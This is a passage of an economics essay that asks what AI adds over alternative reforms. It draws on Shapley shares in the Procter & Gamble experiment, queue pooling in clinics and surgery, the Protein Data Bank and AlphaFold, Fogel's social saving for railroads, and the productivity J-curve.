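The rule divides the corner of the rectangle equally, so widening gets 8 of the 14 extra units and raising gets 6. At Procter & Gamble, AI gets (0.373 + 0.147)/2 = 0.26 and pairing gets (0.245 + 0.019)/2 = 0.13. Dell'Acqua and colleagues do not report these shares, which are calculated from their averages. Each share has a standard error of about 0.08, so AI's probably lies between 0.10 and 0.42, and pairing's between −0.03 and 0.29. AI's share is twice as large, but the difference of 0.128 has a standard error of 0.11, so we cannot conclude from the experiment that AI contributed more than pairing. When the researchers adjust for seniority, experience and similar differences, pairing's share rises to 0.20 and AI's stays at 0.26.

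The Shapley value suits dividing a fixed sum once and for all, such as a bonus or a shared bill, but it is of little use for deciding what to do. A company whose staff work alone would gain 0.373 from adding AI, and one whose staff already work in pairs would gain 0.147. The Shapley value is 0.26, which neither company would gain. It is the average effect a trial would give if half of the participants worked in pairs, which is the formula of Pashley and colleagues with π set to one half. At the hypothetical insurer, the Shapley value of AI is 7.5, although buying the AI either loses 10 or earns 25.

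The shares also depend on how someone lists the causes. Suppose a gain of 12 requires AI, new teams and new training, and disappears if any of them is missing. If the list has two entries, AI and reorganization, each gets 6. If teams and training are separate entries, each of the three causes gets 4, so AI's share falls by a third even though nothing in the organization has changed.

The relevant number for a decision is therefore the effect a change adds to what is already in place. Procter & Gamble already develops early product ideas in small teams that combine R&D and commercial staff, so its baseline is the pair without AI. Against that baseline, AI adds an estimated 0.147 to average quality, less than half of the 0.373 estimated for individuals. A company that has never managed to bring the two departments together could reasonably use the larger figure.

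### Newer models and other kinds of reorganization

No later experiment appears to have repeated this four-group comparison with a newer model. GPT-4 is far weaker than the models of late 2026, and it is unclear how a better model would change the interaction. It might replace more of what a colleague knows, making AI and pairing closer substitutes, but it might also produce so many good ideas that a colleague's help in choosing among them becomes more valuable. At Procter & Gamble, everyone wrote five ideas and developed one. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with roughly 37% for individuals and pairs with AI.

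Other experiments cover only some of the cells. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 people either a human or an AI partner to make advertisements. Teams of one person and an AI made 50% more advertisements per worker and wrote better text, while teams of two people produced better images. This compares Y(1,0) with Y(0,1), so it can show which partner is more useful for a task, but not whether the two are complements. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, describes another experiment comparing teams without AI, teams sharing one AI and teams with an AI for each member. Adding AI improved the teams' solutions by 2 to 4 percentage points. In a separate experiment, individuals who used AI but spent too little time checking its output scored 38% to 44% below teams without AI, which suggests that AI can't always replace a colleague.

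Farach and colleagues kept the AI constant and varied the organization of work. All 388 participants worked for the clothing retailer Gap and had Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Some pairs worked however they liked, while others had to meet by video, talk through their plan and have Copilot write the first draft from the transcript. The pairs with the prescribed method produced fewer and worse documents. But those pairs all worked in the afternoon, while the others worked in the morning, and technical problems kept many from following the method. Of the 165 people the researchers could classify, 77 never managed to meet and only 37 used Copilot jointly as intended. The result is weak evidence about the method itself, but it shows how easily a reorganization designed around AI can break down in practice.

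Data from outside the laboratory show a split between average and top results like the one at Procter & Gamble. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (Kim, Kang and Song, 2026) covers 160,143 launches on Product Hunt, a website for presenting new digital products. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, launches by single founders grew much faster than launches by teams, and by 2025 the gap was nearly 90%. Yet teams took a growing share of the highest daily rankings. AI may have replaced co-founders for simple products and helped teams more with the best ones. Alternatively, founders with modest ideas may have stopped looking for partners, which would make the remaining teams stronger on average even if AI did nothing for them. The study cannot separate these explanations because it compares periods before and after ChatGPT, not founders with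 and without AI.

Whether AI is a complement or a substitute also depends on what it is combined with. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) separates people's skill at solving problems alone from their skill at working with an AI. AI made the first skill matter less and the second matter more. Training staff to work with AI may therefore complement it even where pairing them with a colleague substitutes for it. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a continually updated analysis of many experiments, finds larger gains from AI where people and AI handled different parts of a task. This suggests that dividing the work complements AI, but the experiments also differed in their tasks and participants, and tasks that are easy to divide may suit AI for other reasons.

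## Pooling queues and data, with and without AI

Two clinics that share one waiting list can see their patients sooner without hiring anybody or buying anything. Scientists who put their results in a common archive can answer questions that none of them could answer alone. Both are examples of pooling, which means combining queues, capacity or data that were separate. For simple queues, we can calculate the result with AI, with pooling, with both and with neither. The value of pooled data is harder to calculate, but one of AI's best-known successes, the prediction of protein structures, relied on such data.

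### Two clinics, one queue

Suppose two clinics have one doctor each and stay open around the clock. An average of 0.9 patients an hour arrive at each clinic, and each doctor can treat an average of 1 an hour. The doctors have time for everybody, with 10% to spare, yet the average patient spends 10 hours at the clinic. This happens because patients sometimes arrive in bunches, some take much longer to treat than others, and a doctor can't save idle time from a quiet morning for a busy afternoon.

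The standard model assumes that patients arrive independently, at an average rate of λ an hour. Treatment times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are very long. While busy, a doctor treats an average of μ patients an hour. The doctor sees patients in order of arrival, and nobody leaves before being treated. The load ρ is λ/μ, here 0.9.

In the long run, a clinic goes from n patients to n + 1 as often as it goes back from n + 1 to n. If p_n is the share of time with n patients present, then λ · p_n = μ · p_(n+1), so each share is ρ times the one before. The average number of patients present is therefore ρ/(1 − ρ) = 9. Dividing by the arrival rate gives the average time each one spends there:

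W_separate = 1/(μ − λ) = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 hours

Now let all patients join one queue and go to whichever doctor is free first. The same reasoning, with both doctors busy whenever at least two patients are present, gives

W_pooled = 1/[μ(1 − ρ²)] = 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26 hours

The doctors treat as many patients as before and are still idle 10% of the time. *Asymptotic dimensioning of stochastic service systems* (2017) explains that pooling helps because separate queues can leave one server idle while people wait for another. With separate clinics, this happens 16% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.81).

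Suppose next that an AI tool makes each doctor 10% faster, so that μ rises to 1.1. The table shows the average hours per patient.

| | Separate queues | One shared queue | Saved by pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without AI** | 10.00 | 5.26 | 4.74 |
| **With AI** | 5.00 | 2.75 | 2.25 |
| **Saved by AI** | 5.00 | 2.51 | **−2.49** |

AI saves 5 hours if it is introduced before pooling and about 2.5 if it is introduced after. Measured in hours, the two are substitutes, because each leaves less congestion for the other to relieve. In percentages they hardly interact, since AI cuts the time by 50% without pooling and by 48% with it. AI's Shapley value would be 3.76 of the 7.25 hours saved, but a health service that can pool its lists anyway should expect AI to save only 2.51 hours.

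A 10% gain in speed can halve the time only because the clinics were so close to their limit that it doubles their spare capacity, from 0.1 to 0.2 patients an hour. At a load of 0.5, the same tool would cut the average from 2 hours to 1 hour 40 minutes. Nothing in the formula is specific to AI, so a shorter form that saved the doctors as much time would work equally well. Pooling alone reduces the average time as much as making both doctors 9% faster.

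### Pooled waiting lists in practice

Sunar, Tu and Ziya (2021) point out that the standard result applies when servers and jobs are identical and the jobs make no decisions. But patients may refuse to travel, insist on a particular surgeon or give up on a long queue. *Chasing Tails* (2026) simulates customers who choose whether to join. When more people wanted service than the servers could handle, separate queues usually left customers better off, because too many joined the shared queue despite the wait.

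There should still be plenty of room for pooling in surgery. Many Canadian surgeons keep their own waiting lists, and *Surgeon- and hospital-level variation in wait times for scheduled non-urgent surgery* describes the variation in Ontario's waits as extreme. A family doctor who refers a patient often doesn't know which surgeon could see them first.

Nearly all field studies report shorter waits after pooling, but few are good enough to show how much pooling contributed. *Centralized Intake Models and Recommendations for Their Use* describes a review of ten studies of shared referral lists. All ten found shorter waits to see a specialist, but all had a risk of bias. One of the more persuasive results comes from breast cancer surgery, where the wait fell from 47 to 41 days. Extra capacity can't explain the improvement, because the surgeons had slightly less operating time than before.

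A much larger fall in waits, in the Waterloo-Wellington region of Ontario, is harder to interpret. All cataract surgeons there take part in a shared referral system that began in April 2021. According to Ontario Health's *Cataract Surgery Wait Times*, the average wait dropped from 672 days in November 2022 to 220 in September 2025. There was no comparison region, and the first figure dates from 19 months after the launch. In January 2023 the provincial government also announced that clinics in Kitchener-Waterloo and two other cities would perform 14,000 extra cataract operations a year. Besides pooling referrals, the intake staff check that they are complete and remove duplicates. Patients can still wait for a surgeon of their choice, but those who accept the first available one wait least.

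Hospitals often combine pooling with other reforms. *Countdown to lobectomy* reports that waits for lung cancer surgery fell by up to 27% after a hospital pooled its patients and set up a joint clinic for surgeons and oncologists. Because the hospital made both changes at once, the researchers cannot separate their effects.

In 2025 David Urbach and colleagues simulated different ways of organizing 17,465 hip and knee replacements in Ontario, according to Global News' *The secret to faster hip and knee surgeries?* (2025). Pooling only the referrals for a first consultation helped much less than also letting any surgeon in the region operate, presumably because patients whose referrals alone are pooled still have to join a single surgeon's list for the operation. Replacing surgeons' own lists with regional queues nearly halved waits, according to OR Manager's *Study* (2025). All surgeons took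 part in the simulation, but the researchers acknowledge that adoption would need strong leadership and surgeons' cooperation.

### An emergency department that did better with separate queues

In August 2008 a hospital in northern California stopped pooling patients in the main part of its emergency department. Until then, patients there had waited in a single queue for any free bed, and a nurse assigned them a doctor only once they had a bed. After the change, the nurse assigned a doctor soon after each patient arrived, and each doctor had six beds, two hallway trolleys and two nurses.

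*The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling* (Song, Tucker and Murrell, 2013) compared the change in patients' length of stay with that in an area for minor cases, where the rules stayed the same. In the final version, published in 2015, separate queues shortened the average stay by 17% and the average wait by 9%. For a patient of medium severity, that meant 39 minutes less in the department, including four minutes less waiting to be seen.

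The clinic model treats a doctor's speed as fixed, but these doctors could change theirs. Under the old system, a doctor who slowed down late in a shift could leave the people in the waiting room to a colleague. Under the new system, doctors could see which waiting patients were theirs, and a bed they emptied went to their next patient. Hummy Song told Knowledge at Wharton that doctors began chasing up test results instead of waiting for them to arrive. After the switch, discharges rose more in the hours just before doctors stopped receiving new patients than in the hours after, which fits this explanation, but the difference was only 0.05 patients an hour.

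The doctors do not seem to have saved time by giving worse care. They ordered X-rays about as often as before, and deaths in the department did not rise. Care for minor cases became slower after the switch, which could have made the main area look better by comparison. But in the 2013 draft, a before-and-after comparison of the main area alone gave a similar result.

The study is weaker evidence against pooling than its title suggests. The hospital changed how it allocated beds and nurses along with the queue, so doctors' control over their own beds may have mattered more than separate queues. The old shared queue also lacked much of the textbook advantage of pooling, because nurses assigned patients to doctors in strict rotation instead of sending the next patient to the first free doctor. Both systems that Song and colleagues compared used this rule, and a shared queue without it might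 have done better.

Still, the result exposes a weakness in the model. In the two-clinic example, separate queues would match the shared one if doctors worked 9% faster with their own patients, and motivation could plausibly account for that. People sharing a queue may also be tempted to take on too much. *One at a Time?* (2026) examines emergency doctors who pull several patients from a common pool at once, which may suit the doctor but is worse for the rest of the system. Song thinks pooled queues are probably still more efficient where workers have little discretion over how they work. A manager considering AI for a slow emergency department can therefore compare it with at least two opposite reforms, pooling the queues or giving each doctor a separate one.

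### The Protein Data Bank before AlphaFold

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, which help to explain what the proteins do and which drugs might bind to them. Determining one shape by experiment can take months or years. Since 1971 scientists have deposited the results in the Protein Data Bank, which anyone can use for free. More than 60,000 structural biologists have contributed, according to *RCSB Protein Data Bank (RCSB.org)*.

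Depositing a structure was voluntary at first. In 1989 the International Union of Crystallography asked scientists to deposit their coordinates when they published, though they could delay release for a year. By the end of the 1990s leading journals, including *Nature* and *Science*, required release on publication.

The archive was useful for decades before AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's AI system for predicting protein structures. Researchers looked up individual structures to design drugs and to help solve new structures. They also predicted structures by homology modelling, which uses the known structure of a related protein as a template. The review *Protein Data Bank* says this typically works when more than 40% of the amino acid sequence is identical. As the archive grew, programs could predict the structures of some very small proteins without a template. From 1994, research groups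 tested their methods in a regular contest called CASP by predicting structures that experimenters had solved but not yet released.

*PDBe and PDBe‐KB*, by staff of the archive's European branch, cites an estimate that reproducing the archive's structures would cost about $19 billion. That figure is the cost of the experiments, many of which scientists would have done without an archive. Pooling let everyone else use the results, a benefit that replacement cost cannot measure.

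### What the model added

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on the archive's structures, and the system also uses the sequences of related proteins, which scientists had pooled in other databases. The archive's staff say that such AI would have been impossible without their data. Liang and Zardecki (2025), in *RCSB Protein Data Bank (PDB)*, say that the work behind the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry depended critically on open access to the archive's data. They have an interest in saying so, but they are surely right. Still, the archive doesn't necessarily deserve most of the credit, because it had existed for almost fifty years before predictions became this good. The archive and the model are strong complements: both were necessary for the result, so there is no natural way to split the credit.

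An easier question is what the model added to an archive that already existed. The CASP contest of 2020 comes close to an experiment on this, because all the teams could use the same public structures. John Jumper and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2021 that AlphaFold's median error for a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

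The algorithm explains only part of that gap. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) attributes progress in the field to more computing power and data as well as better learning algorithms. Part of DeepMind's advantage was also institutional, since it had a large team working on one problem for years, which few university laboratories could have organized. An academic group published a similar model, RoseTTAFold, in 2021, but the group had already heard DeepMind outline its method, so we can't infer from its success when somebody else would have developed such a model independently.

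The contribution of the sharing rules is even less certain. Without them the archive would have been smaller, but nobody knows by how much, since many scientists shared their structures before they had to. It is also unclear how much worse AlphaFold would have been with, say, half as many structures. Researchers could test that by retraining the model on smaller samples of the archive, but they still wouldn't know how many structures the rules added.

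The size of the gain depends on what one counts. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* counted just over 180,000 structures of about 55,000 distinct proteins in the archive, when scientists knew almost 220 million protein sequences. AlphaFold's own database now has predictions for more than 214 million, according to *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024*. That is nearly 4,000 times as many proteins, but the ratio overstates AlphaFold's net contribution, because homology modelling could already supply rough structures for many of them. Scientists also still need to check and refine the predictions by experiment, as *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) notes. Jumper himself estimates that AlphaFold has made structural biology about 5–10% more efficient, according to *Quo Vadis?* (2026). This is one person's rough estimate, though he has no obvious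 reason to understate it.

### Which pooled data need AI

Some pooled data are useful without AI because a person can look things up or count cases in them. Suppose a drug harms 1 patient in 10,000. A hospital that gives it to 2,000 people will probably see no cases, but fifty such hospitals that combine their records should expect about ten. Someone with a spreadsheet could notice the problem. AI might find it sooner or find subtler problems, but its net contribution is only the improvement over what the spreadsheet would have shown.

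Other collections are valuable mainly when AI can analyze them, because the useful patterns are spread over more records than anybody could read and are too complicated for simple statistics. Protein sequences are only partly like this, since biologists have long searched sequence databases for relatives of a protein they were studying. But most of the millions of entries would never have interested anyone individually. Models trained on hundreds of millions of sequences pick up information about structure and function that no single entry contains.

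The Protein Data Bank belongs in both groups. Its founders could justify it in 1971 because other scientists would use each structure, without foreseeing AlphaFold. A proposal to pool data today may rest entirely on a model that nobody has built yet, in which case the argument for pooling could fail if the model disappoints.

AI can also be the reason pooling happens. Drug companies hold many protein structures they have never published. In 2025 several of them, including AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson, agreed to train a shared model on such structures without showing them to one another. They could have put the structures in the public archive years earlier, and chemists would have found uses for them without AI, but the companies' competitors would have been able to use them too.

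## Social saving: valuing a technology by its next best alternative

Economic historians have a standard way to value a technology that everybody already uses. They estimate how much more it would cost to do the same work by the next best means, and call the difference the social saving:

social saving = (cost per unit without the technology − cost per unit with it) × quantity now used

Suppose an insurer handles a million claims a year. Each claim costs $10 under its old process, and would cost $7 if the insurer reorganized without new technology or $4 if it reorganized with AI. Compared with the reorganized process, AI is worth (7 − 4) × 1,000,000 = $3 million a year. Comparing it with the old process gives (10 − 4) × 1,000,000 = $6 million, but $3 million of that is the social saving of the reorganization.

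Each cost has to be complete. The $4 must include the AI's licence, the staff who check its output and the correction of its mistakes. The $7, the cost with reform alone, must include a share of the cost of redesigning the work and is usually the hardest to find.

### Fogel's canals

Robert Fogel introduced the method in the early 1960s to value American railroads. Historians generally thought the railroads had been essential to the country's growth, partly because they were everywhere. In *Social savings*, a survey of the method, Leunig (2010) recounts Fogel's reply that if trains had been very slightly cheaper than boats and otherwise no different, they would have taken all the traffic and still been worth very little.

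Fogel calculated what it would have cost in 1890 to carry the same farm products between the same places by river, canal and wagon instead of by rail. Carrying a ton one mile cost about 0.49 cents by water, 0.63 cents by rail and 23.1 cents by wagon. Boats were cheaper per mile than trains but often took longer routes. The railroads' main advantage was that they ran closer to most farms, so farmers needed wagons for only a short distance.

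*Railroads and American Economic Growth* (Donaldson and Hornbeck, 2013) sets out how Fogel reached his total. Without railroads, shipping farm products from the main markets of the Midwest to the East and South would have cost $73 million more a year. Farms within 40 miles of a navigable waterway would have paid up to $94 million more a year to get their crops to those main markets. Fogel assumed that farmers would abandon land further away, losing the roughly $154 million a year it earned in rent. Together these losses come to $321 million a year, or 2.7% of national output.

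The treatment of remote land departs from the formula because hauling a crop a long way by wagon could cost several times what the crop was worth, and nobody would have paid that. The value a railroad adds to a field can't exceed the value of the field's produce.

The 2.7% covers only farm products. Fogel's rougher estimate for all freight was 4.7%. He also studied maps and gradients to design 37 more canals, 5,000 miles in all, that he thought would have been worth building if there had been no railroads. He estimated that they would have avoided 30% of the loss on trade between farms and the main markets.

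Albert Fishlow, who studied the same railroads by the same method, thought the figure for freight in 1890 was at least 10%, as Crafts (2004) notes in *Social Savings as a Measure of the Contribution of a New Technology*. The disagreement is mostly about data. By 1890 nobody was running a canal system that carried the nation's freight, so both men had to guess its costs. More traffic might have clogged the canals, or it might have paid for bigger and cheaper boats. Estimates for AI will face the same uncertainty once few organizations still know how to do the work without it.

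The choice of alternative matters even more. If wagons had been the only other means of transport, the social saving would have exceeded a third of national income, according to Leunig. Estimates for other countries also vary with the alternatives available. Crafts lists 4.1% for freight in England and Wales in 1865, where canals and coastal ships were good substitutes, and 31.5% for Mexico in 1910, which had few waterways. Within the United States, Fishlow attributed only 8% of the saving to the trunk lines, because these busy routes mostly ran where boats already did. Heavy use of a technology is therefore poor evidence of its net contribution. *What If Railroads Didn't Change the World?* (2013), a Chicago Booth Review article on Fogel, suggests asking of any innovation, "What is it substituting for?"

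### Falling prices and elastic demand

The formula values every unit in use today at the full difference in cost, including units that nobody would have bought at the old price. Economists generally prefer to measure the benefit as the gain in consumer surplus, the difference between the most people would pay for something and what they actually pay.

The two measures agree if people would buy the same quantity at either price. Insurance claims come close to this, since people don't have more accidents when claims become cheaper to process. Now suppose the million units are pages of translation, at the same $10, $7 and $4, and that a 1% rise in price reduces the quantity bought by about 1% (an elasticity of −1). Customers who buy a million pages at $4 would have bought only 400,000 at $10. The formula still gives $6 million, but the gain in consumer surplus is about $3.7 million. Against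 the $7 baseline, the formula gives $3 million and the gain in consumer surplus is about $2.2 million.

For a constant elasticity e, Leunig derives the ratio of the two measures:

gain in consumer surplus / social saving = (r^(e+1) − 1) / [(e + 1)(r − 1)]

Here r is the old price divided by the new one. When e is −1, the right-hand side becomes ln(r)/(r − 1). The true gain is then 95% of the social saving if the price falls by 10%, 69% if it halves and 26% if it falls to a tenth. The difference is larger when demand is more elastic. At an elasticity of −2, the true gain is a quarter of the social saving if the price falls by 75%. For passenger trains in England and Wales in 1865, the social saving would be at least 4.5 times the gain in consumer surplus.

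Estimates of AI's value can easily run into this problem when AI makes a task far cheaper. Demirer and colleagues found that AI tools have increased the number of commits far more than the number of software releases. Valuing all of today's code at the cost of writing it by hand would credit AI with a lot of code that nobody would have paid a programmer to write.

Prices can also mislead when historians use them in place of the cost of providing a service, which they rarely know. If a railroad or an AI company lowers its price only by accepting a smaller profit or a loss, its customers gain what its owners lose, and society saves nothing.

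Surveys can also measure consumer surplus directly. *What is generative AI worth?*, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, uses data from July 2026 to measure how much money people would accept to give up generative AI. Respondents have to imagine the next best thing they could use, perhaps a search engine or a colleague's help. They are unlikely to imagine that their employer has reorganized or that a public office has shortened its forms. Such surveys therefore measure AI's value relative to existing institutions, whereas the insurer's $3 million measures it relative to reformed ones.

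Social saving also differs from growth accounting, the usual method for dividing a country's growth among its sources. Growth accountants credit a technology with the return on the capital invested in it, but Fogel left this out because investors would have invested in something else. Crafts shows that the two methods can give very different results for computers and telecommunications. Their contribution to Irish growth was 3.8 percentage points a year in 1995–2000 under growth accounting, but about 0.4 points a year in 1992–99 under a calculation in the style of social saving. The periods differ, but the gap arises mainly because Ireland exported most of the equipment it made, so foreign users got much of the benefit.

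### The production line and the turnpike

The formula can also be applied to innovations that are not machines. Leunig applies it to Ford's production line, which was largely a new way of organizing work, although it also needed new equipment. Ford cut the price of a Model T from $960 in 1909 to $360 in 1916, a fall of $786 in 1916 dollars. It sold 577,036 of them in 1916, so the social saving that year was $453 million, or about 1% of American output.

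That probably overstates what the production line was worth. Ford had already cut the price several times before it started its moving assembly line in 1913. Many buyers would also have gone without a car at the old price, which was more than three times the new one in real terms. With a price elasticity of demand of −1, the gain in consumer surplus would be only about half of the $453 million. That would still be about a quarter of a percent of national output, which is remarkable for one company's reorganization.

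Turnpike trusts were a purer case of institutional change. These were English bodies with legal powers to charge tolls and spend the money on better roads. The economic historian Dan Bogart estimated that they saved at least 1.65% of national income in 1815. Nick von Tunzelmann estimated that all steam engines in Britain saved about 0.2% in 1800. Leunig warns against comparing the two closely, since different people made the estimates for different dates, and steam power was still rare in 1800. The steam engine's social saving surely grew later, but a historian of the period who studied only inventions would have missed the larger of these two savings.

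### How railroads could be worth more than they saved

Fogel considered his figure an upper bound. Without railroads, people would have adapted by shipping less and producing more locally, so the true loss should have been smaller than the cost of moving the same goods by other means. Later research has challenged both his reasoning and the size of his estimate.

Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016) used land prices to estimate the value of railroads. They calculated the cheapest freight route between every pair of counties and scored each county's market access, which rises when populous counties become cheaper to reach. Farmland gained value where access improved between 1870 and 1890. From this relationship they estimated that farmland would have lost 60% of its value without railroads. That is an annual loss of 3.2% of national output, close to Fogel's 2.7%. But the method could not have produced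 a large number, because even losing all farmland would have cost only about 5.35% of national output a year.

*Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024) uses the manufacturing census to look at factories instead. In the average county, factories spent about 80% of their revenue on materials, labour and capital. Hornbeck and Rotemberg interpret most of the remaining 20% or so as a sign that factories were too small, meaning that an extra dollar of inputs would have produced more than a dollar's worth of goods.

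A hypothetical furniture factory could turn another $100 of wood, labour and machinery into $115 worth of furniture, which is roughly the average gap in the study. In a perfectly competitive market, the factory or a rival would expand until the last $100 of inputs added only $100 of output. This factory stays small because it would have to cut its price to sell more, or because no bank will lend to it. Then a railroad makes its wood cheaper and brings more customers within reach, so it expands. Each extra $100 of inputs produces $115 of furniture, and Fogel's calculation leaves out this $15 gain, which is separate from whatever the factory and its customers save on freight.

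The factory is no better at making furniture than before, and the bank is no more willing to lend. The data fit this account. Between 1860 and 1880, counties whose market access rose by one standard deviation more than others' saw the surplus of factory revenue over costs rise by about 20% more. Most of this increase came from using more inputs, mainly in additional factories, while the gaps between the value of inputs and their cost hardly changed. Because railroad companies may have built lines where they expected growth, Hornbeck and Rotemberg also controlled for local construction and relied on changes elsewhere in the network, and found a similar result.

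A comparison between counties cannot give the national loss, because some of one county's growth came at the expense of another, so they used a model of trade among all the counties. Removing the railroads in 1890 while keeping the total population the same would have reduced the economy's surplus by 5.5% of national output. They add this to Fogel's 2.7%, for a total about three times his estimate. If people could also have stayed away from the United States, so that real wages there did not change, the loss of surplus would have been 26.7%.

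| Estimate for 1890 | What it counts | Loss without railroads, % of national output |
|---|---|---|
| **Fogel, farm products** | Dearer transport and abandoned land | 2.7 |
| **Fogel, all freight** | The same, extended roughly to other goods | 4.7 |
| **Donaldson and Hornbeck** | Lower value of farmland | 3.2 |
| **Hornbeck and Rotemberg, same population** | Lost surplus of 5.5, plus Fogel's 2.7 | 8.2 |
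| **Hornbeck and Rotemberg, smaller population** | Lost surplus only | 26.7 |

The 26.7% loss is for a country with 66% fewer people. Most of the missing workers would have produced something elsewhere, which a national estimate ignores. If the population had been a third smaller, roughly what it would have been without immigrants and their American-born children, the loss would have been 14%. The 5.5% figure is a better estimate of how much output the same people would have lost, but it greatly understates the loss to workers, whose real wages fall by about a third in that scenario.

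Both newer figures depend on the gaps. The manufacturing census may have missed some costs, and any missing cost would look like a gap. Hornbeck and Rotemberg also had no comparable data for farms and services, so they assumed the gaps there were the same as in local factories. If only manufacturing had gaps, the 26.7% would fall to 16.5%. An indirect gain is therefore more certain than its size.

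Newer studies find that Fogel's extra canals would have been a poor substitute for railroads. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that the canals would have reduced the 26.7% loss only to 23.5%, avoiding 12% of it. Donaldson and Hornbeck's 2013 draft estimates that the canals would have avoided 13% of the loss in farmland value, and that better country roads would have avoided 20%. The two studies share an author and much of their data, so they don't independently confirm each other. But the distances involved are a reason to believe them. Fogel's canals would have brought most farmland within 40 miles of a waterway, while in 1890 the average farmer hauled crops only about 10 miles to a railroad.

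### Value that depends on faulty markets

If a technology leads people to expand activities that were too small, its direct cost saving understates its value. People could adapt to losing the technology, but those activities would shrink again, which is itself a loss. The ability to adapt therefore no longer guarantees that Fogel's figure is an upper bound. In a 2025 lecture, *Amplified Gains from Transportation Infrastructure Investments*, Hornbeck concluded that social savings "are not a meaningful upper bound". The understatement is likely to be largest for technologies that many industries use, such as railroads and AI.

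The same argument gives institutions a larger role. In the model, the railroads' 5.5% indirect gain would have been zero without the gaps, leaving roughly the direct saving. Part of the railroads' value therefore depended on monopoly, poor access to credit and other faults that railroads did not fix. For that part of the gain, railroads and market reform were substitutes.

Reform could also have achieved far more. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that removing every gap in 1890, with the railroads in place and the population unchanged, would have raised productivity by 30%. Demsetz objected to this kind of ideal, and nobody knew how to remove all the gaps or what it would have cost. Hornbeck considers it hard to make places more efficient and easy to expand activity in inefficient ones. That is a fair defence of building railroads first, but it doesn't show that none of the reforms was feasible.

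Markets today have similar faults. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that the gap in American manufacturing was around 0.3 of revenue in 1997, compared with about 0.13 in their historical estimate. AI could therefore have large indirect benefits too, but only if it expands activities that are too small. A firm that uses AI to produce the same output with fewer people gets only the direct saving. If the people it dismisses move to work where they add less, the indirect effect could be negative.

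Suppose cheaper claims handling lets the insurer sell small policies it used to refuse. These policies cost it an extra $10 million a year and are worth $11.5 million to customers. AI's net contribution compared with the reorganized process then rises from $3 million to $4.5 million. But the added $1.5 million exists only because too few insurers were competing for those customers. If a regulator had opened the market earlier, and rivals had expanded until another policy was worth no more than it cost, AI would again be worth about $3 million.

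## Organization capital and the national productivity figures

Social saving works best for a single product with a known cost, such as freight. For a whole economy, economists usually use growth accounting, which divides output growth between measured inputs and a remainder. The remainder includes technology, better management and anything else that statisticians can't measure, though people often read it as technology alone.

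### What the residual contains

The simplest version assumes that a country's output Y depends on its capital K (machines, buildings and software), its hours of work L and its total factor productivity A:

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

Here α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, often about a third. Dividing by L and converting to growth rates gives

growth of Y/L = α × growth of K/L + growth of A

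The left-hand side is labour productivity growth. The term with K/L is capital deepening, the effect of giving each worker more equipment. If output per hour grows by 2.5% and capital per hour by 3%, capital deepening accounts for 1 percentage point and total factor productivity for the other 1.5. Economists calculate those 1.5 points by subtraction because they can't observe them directly, and the economist Moses Abramovitz called this remainder a measure of our ignorance.

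Anything that raises output without adding measured capital or hours goes into A, including better shift rotas and rules that let efficient firms take customers from wasteful ones. Other gains don't appear in the growth accounts. When two clinics pool their queues, for example, patients spend fewer hours waiting, but measured output stays the same because the doctors treat as many people as before.

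Gains from technology also don't always go into A, the residual. A company that buys servers to run AI adds to its capital, so part of its gain counts as capital deepening. If it subscribes to the same AI instead, it adds no capital, and a simple comparison of revenue per worker puts its gain in the residual.

Economists can try to split the residual itself. Agyekum (2026), in *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?*, writes the logarithm of a firm's productivity as a baseline plus an AI component. In slightly different notation,

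ω = ω₀ + D · δ(u) · h(t)

where D is 1 if the firm has adopted AI, δ(u) is the long-run gain when the firm uses AI with intensity u, and h(t) rises from 0 to 1 with the time since adoption. Good management is part of ω₀. But if a firm reorganizes because it has adopted AI, the gain from the reorganization becomes part of δ, and the equation can't separate it. Agyekum has so far tested the method only on made-up data, to check that it recovers effects built into them.

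### The productivity J-curve

Organization capital is the lasting knowledge and routines that belong to a firm and make its production more efficient. Examples include a tested way of handling complaints and a shared understanding of which machine to repair first. Firms spend money to build it, but most of that spending appears in their accounts as ordinary wages.

Suppose a manufacturer has 100 employees and produces $10 million of goods a year. For one year it takes 10 of them off production to redesign the work. Output falls to $9 million, and measured productivity falls by 10%. But the ten also produced a better way of working. If that is worth $1.5 million, the true output of the year was $10.5 million. The next year everybody returns to production, and the new methods raise output to $11 million. Measured productivity rises by 22%, while true output grows by less than 5%.

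Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this dip and recovery the productivity J-curve in a 2021 article on general-purpose technologies, which many industries use and keep improving. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) describes electricity, computers and AI as following the same course, because each requires firms to redesign processes and train staff before output grows.

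The dip can also be a real loss of output, not just an unrecorded investment, as when machines stand idle while people learn to use them. The shape of the curve isn't evidence about technology in either case, since the manufacturer in the example bought nothing new and its figures still form a J.

### Factories before and after the electric motor

Robert Solow joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, a remark that Fortune (2026) revived for AI. The economic historian Paul David answered Solow in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) by comparing computers with electric motors. Edison's company opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the power driving machinery in American factories. Their share passed half only around 1920, and manufacturing productivity then began to grow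 much faster.

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. Each machine had to stand where a belt could reach it. Factories had several floors to keep the shafts short, and a shaft had to turn even if only one machine on it was in use. At first, many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Engineers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one part of the plant without stopping the rest. Owners were slow to make this change partly because their old factories still worked and were not worth scrapping.

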